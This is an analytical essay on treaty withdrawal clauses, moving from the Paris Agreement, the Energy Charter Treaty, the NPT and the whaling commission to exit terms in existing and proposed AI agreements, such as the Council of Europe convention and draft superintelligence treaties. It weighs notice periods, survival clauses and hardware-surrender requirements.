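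Schmidt's 7.9 per cent can't be applied directly to these exits. His data end in 2010, and his method needs a group of non-members for comparison, but the Paris Agreement and the WHO have hardly any. His results held when he removed individual countries from the data, so the United States was not driving them, but this check does not measure the effect on the United States itself.

American withdrawals have had a modest effect on other states' commitment so far. No party followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement after the 2017 announcement, and Nicaragua and Syria joined that autumn. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, finds that public support in other countries largely survives an American withdrawal, and thinks a wave of withdrawals is unlikely. The WHO fared slightly worse, since Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would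 follow the United States in leaving.

The WHO's remaining members adopted the pandemic treaty in May 2025. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that this might not have been possible if the United States had still been taking part. However, the United States had already taken part in almost three years of negotiations, so its absence explains at most the final stage.

Withdrawals may also hurt the United States in ways that counts of ratifications miss. A government can sign a treaty with the United States and still prepare for a US exit after the next election, for example by asking for money in advance or delaying its own costly steps. Such caution would be reasonable, since the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice in just over five years, but none of these studies measures it.

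## Does a right to leave help correct a bad agreement?

Governments that prepare for a partner's exit lose some of the benefit of a good agreement. But an agreement can also turn out to be a mistake, and then its members need a way to correct it. Correctability is the degree to which members can notice that a rule is wrong and undo it.

A state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty frees itself from the treaty's obligations, at least once any survival clause has expired. The treaty still binds the other parties, and it changes for them only if the departure, or the threat of it, persuades them to change it. Helfer similarly distinguishes tools that a state uses alone, which typically reduce risk only for that state, from collective tools such as amendment, which generally reduce risk for every party.

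Sometimes a departure changes the rule for nearly everyone. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old GATT, which had special provisions for developing countries, and joined the new World Trade Organization, whose members had to accept its agreements as a package. According to Helfer, this forced developing countries to accept terms that suited American and European interests. Many of those countries would not have considered the change a correction. Members often disagree about whether a rule is wrong, and a powerful state can use exit to impose its own view.

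### The other routes

| Route | Who must agree | How long it takes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The leaving state alone | Usually six or twelve months, plus any survival period | The rule stays |
| Amendment | Often all or most members, who must then ratify | Usually years | The rule stays |
| Review conference | Usually everyone, by consensus | About every five years under the NPT | The rule stays |
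| Fixed term | The members that want to renew | Until the set date | The treaty ends |
| Escape clause | The state using it, if it meets the conditions | Often quick, but the relief is temporary | The rule stays |

Of these routes, only a fixed term puts the burden on the rule's supporters, who have to win agreement to keep it. But a useful treaty can then lapse because its members are quarrelling about something else.

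Some investment treaties instead renew automatically. Huikuri and Shim found that 35 per cent of the treaties they coded allow exit only during set windows, and 3 per cent allow it at any time. Under the 2008 treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg union, a government that missed the twelve-month window would be bound for another twenty years.

### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty, in force since 1998, protects foreign investors in energy and lets them sue governments before arbitrators. Western governments wanted it mainly to make investment in the former Soviet bloc safer, but investors can use it against Western governments too. According to Schaugg's *Why the Energy Charter Treaty Modernization Doesn't Deliver for Climate*, the fossil fuel industry has brought more claims under this treaty than under any other.

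A member can leave on one year's notice, but a survival clause protects existing investments for another twenty years. The European Parliament's *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (2022) warns that such clauses disproportionately burden future policymakers. It describes this treaty as a special problem because of its long survival period and rigid amendment procedure.

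Italy was the first to leave, in 2016, reportedly to save the membership fee. That January the Italian government refused to let Rockhopper, a British company, produce oil from a field off the Adriatic coast, because parliament had just banned drilling near the shore. Rockhopper was still able to bring a claim in 2017, more than a year after Italy's exit, because it had invested before Italy left and Italy's survival period runs until 2036. In 2022 the arbitrators awarded it about €190 million plus interest. A review panel annulled the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had failed to disclose information about his past, but the rules let Rockhopper take its claim to a new tribunal.

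Members had meanwhile been trying to reform the treaty. Bonnechère, in *Amendments to the Energy Charter Treaty*, counts 15 rounds of talks, which produced an agreement in principle in June 2022. Several members then announced that they would leave, mostly citing climate change, and the conference did not hold the vote planned for that November. Tropper (2024), in *The Completion of the Modernisation of the ECT and the Provisional Application*, attributes the two-year delay to disagreement among EU members over whether to support the reform.

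A compromise in May 2024 ended the deadlock. The EU would leave, and member states that wanted to stay could approve the reform or at least not oppose it. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU officially withdraws from Energy Charter Treaty* (2024) reports the EU Council's view that the compromise also unblocked the reform for members outside the EU. The treaty's conference adopted the reform on 3 December 2024. Members have continued to leave. Romania gave notice in May 2026 and will leave on 23 May 2027, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026).

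Fietta's *Contracting Parties approve amendments to the Energy Charter Treaty* explains that the reformed treaty explicitly recognises governments' right to regulate and commits them to honour their obligations under the Paris Agreement. Schaugg thinks the treaty can still hinder climate policy. It has applied provisionally since September 2025, except to members that opted out. According to IISD's *Modernised ECT adopted by the ECT Conference* (2025), it will enter fully into force only when three-quarters of members have ratified it, and then only among those that have.

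The first withdrawal announcements delayed reform, but the EU's later decision to leave removed the disagreement that was holding it up. Negotiators had settled the main terms by June 2022, before most of the departures, so there is little sign that the departures won better terms.

Leaving was not clearly the faster remedy for the departing states either. Under the 2022 terms, the EU and Britain would have stopped protecting existing fossil fuel investments on their territory about ten years after the changes took effect. A state that left had to protect them for twenty years after its exit, though it owed new investors no protection.

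### Can members cancel a survival clause?

EU governments have tried to cancel the survival clause among themselves. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the treaty's arbitration article does not cover disputes between an EU state and an investor from another EU state, but arbitrators kept accepting such cases. In June 2024, member states issued a joint declaration restating the ruling's position and prepared a formal agreement. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Energy Charter Treaty member states sign declaration and initial inter se agreement* explains that they wanted the declaration as well because it took effect immediately, while ratifying the agreement would take longer.

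The agreement attached to *Decision (EU) 2025/1904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) declares that the survival clause never applied to these disputes, whether a state left before the agreement or leaves after it. The agreement does not repeal the clause, probably because governments did not want to concede that investors had rights to lose.

Every EU member except Hungary signed the agreement in February 2026, and it took effect that June. By September, Sweden, Germany, France and Bulgaria had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). Arbitrators may still disregard the agreement, as they disregarded the court's ruling, and investors may ask courts outside the EU to enforce their awards. The agreement also does not affect the rights of investors from non-EU countries such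 as Britain and Japan.

A similar question arose when EU members agreed in 2020 to end the bilateral investment treaties between them, along with the survival clauses. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses* (2022) notes that lawyers disagree about whether such clauses apply only when one state leaves, or also when both agree to end the treaty. If they apply only when one state leaves, they would protect investors against a sudden change by one government and still let both governments correct a shared mistake. Investors can object that they relied on the promised protection when they invested.

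### Do long survival clauses keep states in?

*Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2020) reports that the survival period lasts ten years in 56 per cent of the treaties the UN's trade and development body has mapped, and fifteen years in another 20 per cent. A longer period might discourage governments from leaving, since leaving brings them less relief.

Wu (2024) found the reverse in *Strategized Exit*, a study of 473 two-party investment treaties, 160 of which one party ended on its own. When a treaty's status changed, a longer survival period made it more likely that one state had ended the treaty alone and less likely that both had agreed to replace or end it. The study compares ways of changing a treaty, so it does not show that long survival periods make governments more likely to abandon treaties in the first place.

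Wu explains the pattern as a bargaining tactic. When a government ends an investment treaty, existing investors stay protected for the survival period, but new investors from the partner country lose protection at once. The partner therefore has a reason to negotiate a replacement. Indonesia, for example, let its treaty with Singapore end in June 2016, when Singapore was its largest foreign investor. An Indonesian official said countries wanting to extend the old obligations would have to negotiate a new treaty. Singaporean investments already in Indonesia remained protected until June 2026, and the two governments signed a new treaty in 2018.

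The explanation does not fully account for the finding, because new investors lose protection immediately, however long the survival period is. Wu acknowledges this in a second draft, written a month later, and instead attributes the finding mainly to a country's improved reputation among investors. The first draft's main result also rests on only 212 observations. The selection problem arises here too, since negotiators tended to choose stricter terms for partners they distrusted.

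Wu's first draft suggests that the tactic is most common when the country receiving investment has a weakening economy, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Huikuri argues in *Constraints and Incentives* that a state can demand renegotiation when its economic position has improved relative to its partner's, because it has better alternatives and a more credible threat to leave. The evidence at least suggests that a long survival clause does not always prevent exit. It also shows how exit can help correct a two-party treaty, since one government can end the old rule for both and leave its partner to decide whether to negotiate a new one.

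### The NPT's one decision on its own future

Article X(2) of the NPT required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted the treaty to be permanent from the start, but Italy, West Germany and others were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons forever under an untested agreement.

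The conference that met in New York in April 1995 could extend the NPT but not rewrite it. The nuclear powers can veto amendments to the treaty, but they could not veto its extension, so the other members could ask for something in return for their votes. Indonesia and some other non-aligned states favoured successive 25-year periods, which would have let them bargain over disarmament repeatedly. Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors for an indefinite extension, enough for a majority.

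On 11 May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. They also agreed on stronger reviews and a list of disarmament aims, including a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. A separate resolution called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, and the Middle East zone has not been created.

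States that feel cheated can no longer refuse to renew the treaty. They can complain at the review conferences, the last three of which failed, or leave. If the treaty had instead been extended for 25-year periods, the next decision on renewal would have come in 2020, and the nuclear powers would have had more reason to keep their promises in the meantime. But a dispute in 2020 might also have put the treaty at risk, and some governments might have kept open the option of building nuclear weapons in case it lapsed. Supporters of the indefinite extension gave up a built-in chance to reconsider because they wanted to remove that uncertainty.

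### Japan and the whaling commission

Japan tried for decades to change the whaling rules before it left the International Whaling Commission. The commission, created by a 1946 convention, needs a three-quarters majority to change catch limits. In 1982 it voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to reconsider the decision by 1990. The suspension is still in force. Japan lodged an objection that would have exempted it, but withdrew the objection under American pressure and kept catching whales under an exception for scientific research.

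In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission allow some commercial whaling and make its own rules easier to change. Members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. Under the whaling convention, a member can leave on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January, and Japan announced on 26 December that it would leave. Its commercial whalers set out on 1 July 2019.

Leaving freed Japan from the suspension, but most other members are still bound by it. Norway is exempt because it kept its objection to the 1982 vote. By leaving, Japan also lost the right to hunt in the Antarctic under the convention's research exception, and it has since hunted only in its own waters. Iceland has both an exemption and a vote because it rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the suspension.

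### When the critics leave

Departures can make a bad rule harder to correct, because the members who most want to change it no longer vote. This fits Hirschman's point that an easy exit can silence complaints. Supporters of whaling already lacked the votes to lift the suspension, and Japan's exit left them with one fewer. It also made it harder for them to block new restrictions. In 2024 a proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary, which Japan had long opposed, fell just short of the three-quarters majority it needed.

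The Energy Charter Treaty shows that the effect of critics leaving depends on how they were using their votes. The EU had pushed for reform, but by late 2022 its member states disagreed and were blocking a decision, so its departure let the remaining parties proceed. If those parties had opposed the reform, the same departure would have removed its main supporters. The EU also gave up its say over any further changes, although its member states may face claims under the survival clause until the 2040s.

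## What do AI agreements and proposals say about leaving?

Italy left the energy treaty and Japan left the whaling treaty after each had been in force for many years. No state has left an international agreement on AI, and the first binding AI treaty has not yet taken effect. Most other international commitments on AI are political pledges that a government or company can drop without notice. The strictest exit terms are in a draft that no government has adopted.

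### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its parties agree to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Under Article 35, a party may denounce the convention at any time by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The party need not give a reason or have been a member for a minimum period. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so notices received on 2 January and 31 January both take effect on 1 May. This notice period is shorter than usual, and the convention has no survival clause.

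Changing the convention is much harder than leaving it. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and then every party must accept it.

Governments may seldom want to leave the convention, because it requires little of them where the stakes are highest. It does not cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use.

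A party can loosen some obligations without leaving. When it joins, it declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or deal with them by "other appropriate measures", and it may change that declaration at any time. Norway and the EU chose the first option and Ukraine the second. A party can also remove a territory it has listed by giving the same notice as for a full exit, so a case like Greenland's would require only written notice.

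A state expelled from the Council of Europe would keep its obligations under the Council's AI convention, whereas expulsion ended Russia's obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. The other parties to the AI convention may restrict an expelled state's participation in their meetings, which implies that it remains a party.

In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, listed the EU and 20 countries as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

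Until then, nobody has a membership to end. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. In 2002, the United States sent the UN a short letter saying that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court's statute, which it had signed but not ratified.

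### Pledges with no exit clause

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents.

These are political understandings, so either government can end them by declining the next meeting. In July 2024, China similarly suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

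If one side stopped sending alerts through the incident channel, the other could not easily tell whether it had left or had no incidents to report. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents the channel covers, what information the two sides will share or when it will start, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. With that threshold, a government that learned of an unreported incident could at least complain that the other had broken the agreement.

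The two governments have kept talking since September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This understanding is also oral, and either leader could disown it.

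A binding treaty between the two does not seem close. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

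A company could leave the accord by no longer doing what it promised. It would risk angering a government that buys its products and can regulate it. It might also face a claim for deception under consumer law if it kept telling customers that it was following the accord. Neither risk depends on how much warning it gives, so it has little reason to announce its departure in advance.

A company can drop a promise in its own safety policy even more easily. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No other company or government had to agree. The new policy took effect on 24 February. If the pledge had been a treaty obligation with six months' notice,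 and Anthropic had given notice that day, it would have remained bound until late August.

Anthropic at least published the change, so outsiders could see what it had dropped and criticise the decision. A company that kept the pledge in writing but ignored it would be harder to hold to account.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current methods. A draft treaty on the book's website would ban ASI development worldwide and create an agency, the ISIA, to verify the ban.

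The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty has no end date. Article XV contains a supreme-interests clause almost identical to the NPT's, but with a notice period of 12 months instead of three. The clause is looser in one respect, because a withdrawing state has to notify only the ISIA and does not have to describe the events behind its decision.

The draft is far stricter about what happens during those 12 months. The departing state must help the ISIA certify that the state will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its large clusters of AI chips, and equipment such as advanced chipmaking machines, out of its territory under the agency's supervision to a place under ISIA-approved control, or else disable them permanently.

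Article XV goes further than the proposals for tightening the NPT, because a withdrawing state must give up even equipment it made itself. A similar rule in the NPT would require Iran to surrender or destroy its home-built centrifuges before leaving.

The draft requires a departing state to remove the chips, but it does not clearly make removal a condition of leaving or specify what happens if the chips are still there after 12 months. A government could therefore refuse to remove them, wait out the year and claim to be free of the treaty. The other parties could reply that it had not left validly, which would repeat the dispute over North Korea's announced withdrawal from the NPT.

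### Protective action after exit

The If Anyone Builds It draft relies on a threat to deal with a state that withdraws and then pursues ASI. Under Article XII, any party may take "Protective Actions" against a state or private group if credible evidence shows that it is trying to develop or deploy ASI, or is about to. The target need not be a party to the treaty, and Article XV specifies that a state remains subject to these actions after it withdraws.

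Protective actions include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use a protective action to take territory or change a government. It must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and must stop once the ISIA certifies that the forbidden work has ended.

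No outside body has to approve an action beforehand. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action and reports to the parties, but the data centre may already have been destroyed by then.

The legal basis for acting against a state that has left is weak. The parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty cannot bind a state outside it without that state's consent. Supporters could answer that the departing state accepted Article XV when it joined, and that its consent continues after withdrawal, as it would under a survival clause. But the UN Charter prevails over other treaties, and it forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The drafters appeal to self-defence, arguing that ASI would threaten every country too quickly for anyone to wait. Many governments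 reject pre-emptive self-defence, especially when no armed attack is imminent.

### Is it a right to leave in more than name?

A state that left under Article XV would no longer have to accept routine inspections. It would also be free to answer a protective action with sanctions of its own, which parties promise not to do.

A state that left would gain very little freedom over AI. Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft lets only parties own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them. A member can keep some of this hardware under supervision but has to give it up if it leaves. If a member became convinced that its scientists could build ASI safely, it could resign, but it would have to surrender its hardware first and could expect an attack if it tried to build more. To build ASI, it would have to persuade the other parties to change the ban,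 which it could do more easily as a member with a vote.

Article XV lets states end their membership but gives them almost no way to escape the main obligation. Customary law can also bind a state that has left a treaty, as the ban on torture does, but it does not forbid building ASI.

In practice, the clause would restrain small countries more than the United States or China. Bombing data centres would be dangerous anywhere, but the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so bombing theirs could start a nuclear war. They could therefore leave and keep their chips with less fear of attack.

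### Other proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, published a draft agreement in 2025. It would limit the computation used to train AI, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also ban research that advances ASI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its drafters think these measures would be enough today, but warn that advances in AI could make them less effective.

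This warning matters for any exit clause that depends on removing hardware. If researchers learned to train dangerous systems on a few ordinary chips, a departing state could hand over every large cluster and still build such a system. It would also keep its scientists and their knowledge.

The conditional AI safety treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 would leave developers freer at first. Projects that use more than a set amount of computation would need audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. The paper recommends what a treaty should do, but it is not a finished treaty text with final clauses.

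If governments turned it into a treaty and left out an exit clause, the Vienna Convention's presumption against withdrawal would apply. A member could still argue that the nature of the treaty implied a right to leave, but this would be hard to judge. A treaty that regulates a commercial technology because it might be catastrophic resembles both a trade agreement, which Waldock listed as implying a right to leave, and a disarmament treaty, which he listed as not implying one.

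The timing of withdrawal would matter more than in most treaties, because the main burden would come all at once, with an order to pause. If the Council of Europe's exit terms applied, a government could give notice on the day of the order and be free of it in about four months.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, have suggested that an international project to build advanced AI could learn from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed a temporary agreement in 1964 that they planned to replace, and permanent terms took effect in 1973.

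Under the 1964 Intelsat agreement, a country could leave three months after notifying the US government. The country's telephone authority or company then had to pay what it already owed, plus a share of the future costs of contracts that Intelsat had signed before the notice. If there was no agreement on the sum, Intelsat's governing committee set it.

This covers money but not what a partner could take from an AI project when it leaves. A country that left Intelsat could not take the satellites, but a partner with a copy of a trained model could keep running it after leaving. The project would therefore have to decide in advance who may hold copies and whether a departing member must delete its own.

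### The terms side by side

The last two rows assume that governments adopt the proposals in the form described.

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | How a member leaves | Notice | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force; one ratification | By letter, without a reason | Three to four months | Responsibility for earlier breaches |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political understanding | Stops taking part | None | Nothing |
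| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Stops complying | None | Nothing under the accord |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Dropped in February 2026 | The company rewrote its policy | None | Nothing under the pledge |
| *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty | Proposal | Decides that its supreme interests are in danger, and gives up its chips | 12 months | Exposure to protective action, including military strikes |
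| Conditional AI safety treaty with no exit clause | Proposal | Must show that the parties intended, or the treaty implies, a right to leave | At least 12 months | Responsibility for earlier breaches |
| Joint AI project on Intelsat's 1964 terms | Proposal | Notifies the host government | Three months | Debts and a share of costs already agreed |

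## Should an AI agreement include a right to leave?

Researchers who want governments to limit AI disagree about how easily a state should be able to leave an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender large chip clusters, as in the If Anyone Builds It draft. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice and would not require the state to give anything up.

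Both proposals would cap the computation used to train AI. Scher and colleagues worry about a member that leaves to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), whereas Finke worries about a country outside the agreement that catches up while the members hold back. He assumes that the NATO states and China have signed, that a few less capable countries have not, and that members can't switch off one another's chips.

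### Would powerful states join without an exit?

Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want a plausible way out before they sign. Without one, a government that changes its mind is more likely to break the agreement.

A right to leave may make countries more willing to join an AI agreement, and American history offers some support for this. Some senators might have rejected the 1963 test ban treaty without an exit clause, and Congress reserved the right to withdraw before the United States joined the World Health Organization. The great powers did all join the United Nations without an exit clause, but their veto made the lack of one less worrying.

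Under the AI agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that makes amendments by consensus, so each could block any amendment it disliked. But this veto would protect them only against new burdens. If either government came to regret the original limits, it would need the other's consent to loosen them.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. One of his reasons is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of the main naval powers. This is poor evidence for his view, because that treaty had a withdrawal clause. Any party could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, effective no earlier than the end of 1936, and Japan did so.

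Omitting a withdrawal clause might not completely prevent members from leaving. Finke thinks a member could claim a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider seemed likely to overtake it. That claim would probably fail, since the Vienna Convention's rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators of an AI treaty would surely have discussed outside rivals.

### Correcting a bad limit

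The first limits could easily be wrong. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computer operations, less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they chose a low figure because a limit set too high could be disastrous.

A right to leave helps only when the limit is too strict. A government that thinks it is can leave and, if it keeps its chips, train larger models. Leaving doesn't help a government that thinks the limit is too loose, because other countries' AI still endangers it and it loses its say in tightening the rules. Even when the limit is too strict, leaving fixes the problem only for the state that leaves, as it did when Japan left the International Whaling Commission.

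Revision can correct both kinds of mistake. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body could adjust definitions and methods unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. The Council could amend the main text without waiting for other members to ratify, and it would hold a review conference every three years. This would be far quicker than amending the NPT, but members outside the Council would have to accept changes they had not agreed to.

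### Protection from the enforcers

Members without a seat on the Council have a good claim to an exit. Suppose the United States and China agreed to raise the limits for themselves and keep everyone else's where they were. Other countries could recommend a different amendment, but the Council would not have to adopt it. Daßler and colleagues found that exit clauses are more common in organisations that can outvote a member, and countries without a Council seat would be in a weaker position than a member that can be outvoted.

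Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian purposes. They think a race to ASI carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

Leaving would do little to protect a country from a captured Council. The country would first have to give up its large chip clusters under the Council's oversight, and would remain exposed to protective action afterwards. A seat on the Council, or a court that could overrule it, would protect the country better. The draft provides for adding states to the Council, but mainly mentions those with significant power or leverage over AI.

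### What one leaver could do

The main argument against an easy exit is that ASI built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Scher and colleagues therefore want no state, inside or outside the agreement, to be free to build it. They also fear that one withdrawal would start a race. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a powerful state's withdrawal makes other withdrawals more likely, and any country able to build ASI soon would count as powerful.

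No past exit tests the claim about irreversible harm. North Korea acquired dozens of warheads after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and other countries have had two decades to adjust. If Scher and colleagues are right about ASI, countries would have no such time to adjust. They point out that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, though estimates vary widely. Someone who worries mainly about unemployment or cyberattacks can accept an exit more readily, because the remaining members could still respond after a state left. Much of the disagreement about exit rights therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

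The gain from leaving first might also exceed any penalty for leaving, as in the earlier example where no single penalty worked. This would be true for a government that expected ASI to give it lasting military dominance. Finke assumes that damage to a state's reputation would be the main restraint, but Schmidt estimates that states share only 8 per cent fewer treaties after a lawful exit, which suggests that this restraint is weak.

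Scher and colleagues answer that no country would gain from building ASI, since it would destroy that country along with the rest. Governments that believed this would have little reason to leave the agreement. To restrain the others, the draft relies on removing their chips and threatening force.

A leading AI power could also win concessions by threatening to leave. The United States got better postal rates this way, but Iran has gained little visible benefit from threatening to leave the NPT. By Finke's figures, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so other members would find an American threat hard to ignore. A country with no large data centres would have much less to bargain with.

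For the states that stay, the best argument in favour of a lawful exit is that it gives them warning. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists "orderly withdrawal" among the draft's alternatives to military conflict. Without a lawful exit, a government that wants to leave has to cheat or walk out. But North Korea had expelled its inspectors before it announced that it was leaving, and the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile years before either country left the INF Treaty. Members of an AI agreement would still need inspections to catch a government that trained AI in secret and never gave notice.

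### The notice period in numbers

The usefulness of a warning depends partly on how much AI improves before the exit takes effect. One measure of improvement is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer, at 4.2 months in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and roughly four months in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

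If the length doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) over a notice period of *t* months.

| Notice period | Where it appears | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | NPT | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 months | Scher and colleagues' draft | 8 times | 17 times |
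| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | 64 times | 295 times |

The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows little time, requiring 90 days' notice of withdrawal, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. To illustrate the table, suppose the best AI could complete 16-hour tasks on the day a state gave notice. If that task length doubled every four months, the best AI a year later could complete 128-hour tasks, or about three weeks of full-time work.

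These figures measure only the length of tasks AI can do. An AI that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, and a much smaller improvement could matter more if it let AI do most AI research. The recent trend is also uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its tests could not reliably measure tasks longer than 16 hours.

A working treaty would also change the trend. Finke expects that under a cap on computation, AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms, but more slowly. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, to slow AI progress further. The table therefore fits an outside rival or a cheating member better than it fits members that keep to the limits.

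Finke also arrives at four months, but with a different argument. He imagines an outside country that has just acquired enough chips to match the members and has started building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member bound by 12 months' notice might have to wait eight months after its rival was ready, long enough for two doublings at the recent rate. Finke adds that his argument assumes members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's build-up. If they could track chips worldwide, they would have less need for a quick exit.

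But the same short notice would give the remaining members only four months to respond to a state's departure. The departing state's options would then depend heavily on its hardware. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half capacity, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. Sixteen chips, roughly the most they would allow outside monitored sites, would need about four years.

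A longer notice period does little good if a withdrawing state keeps its data centres running, because the state can use the time to prepare to exceed the limits as soon as its obligations end, much as the United States tested a missile sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended. Negotiators could forbid some preparations, such as building new data centres, but could hardly stop a government from making plans or gathering data.

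### Comparing the designs

Several designs try to keep some right to leave while limiting the damage an exit can do.

| Design | Commitment | Correctability | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit only after dismantling | High, if others can compel the dismantling | Low for the leaving state, which can't act on its objection | Inspectors, backed by sanctions or force |
| Inspections that outlast membership | Moderate, since others could see a build-up but might not stop it | Little effect | Inspectors, if the former member admits them |
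| Fixed term with collective renewal | High at first, lower as the end approaches | High, because limits lapse without support | The members, who would have to resist early preparation |
| Escape clause that needs approval | High if approval is rare | Moderate, for specific problems | The approving body, with access to the data centres |
| Easier exit from minor duties than from core limits | High for the core | High for the minor duties | The treaty's ordinary bodies, plus special measures for the core |

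Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find a past withdrawal clause that demands as much dismantling as the one they propose. They mention hardware that would make the demand easier to enforce. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the facilities. Governments could instead require new chips to have licences from several countries, so that a departing state's chips would stop working when the others refused to renew the licences. Members could also keep their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

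None of these measures is in the draft, though Scher and colleagues think some investment could make more of them available. All three would give governments power over one another well before any member left. During a trade dispute, for instance, one member might threaten to stop renewing licences for chips that another's hospitals relied on.

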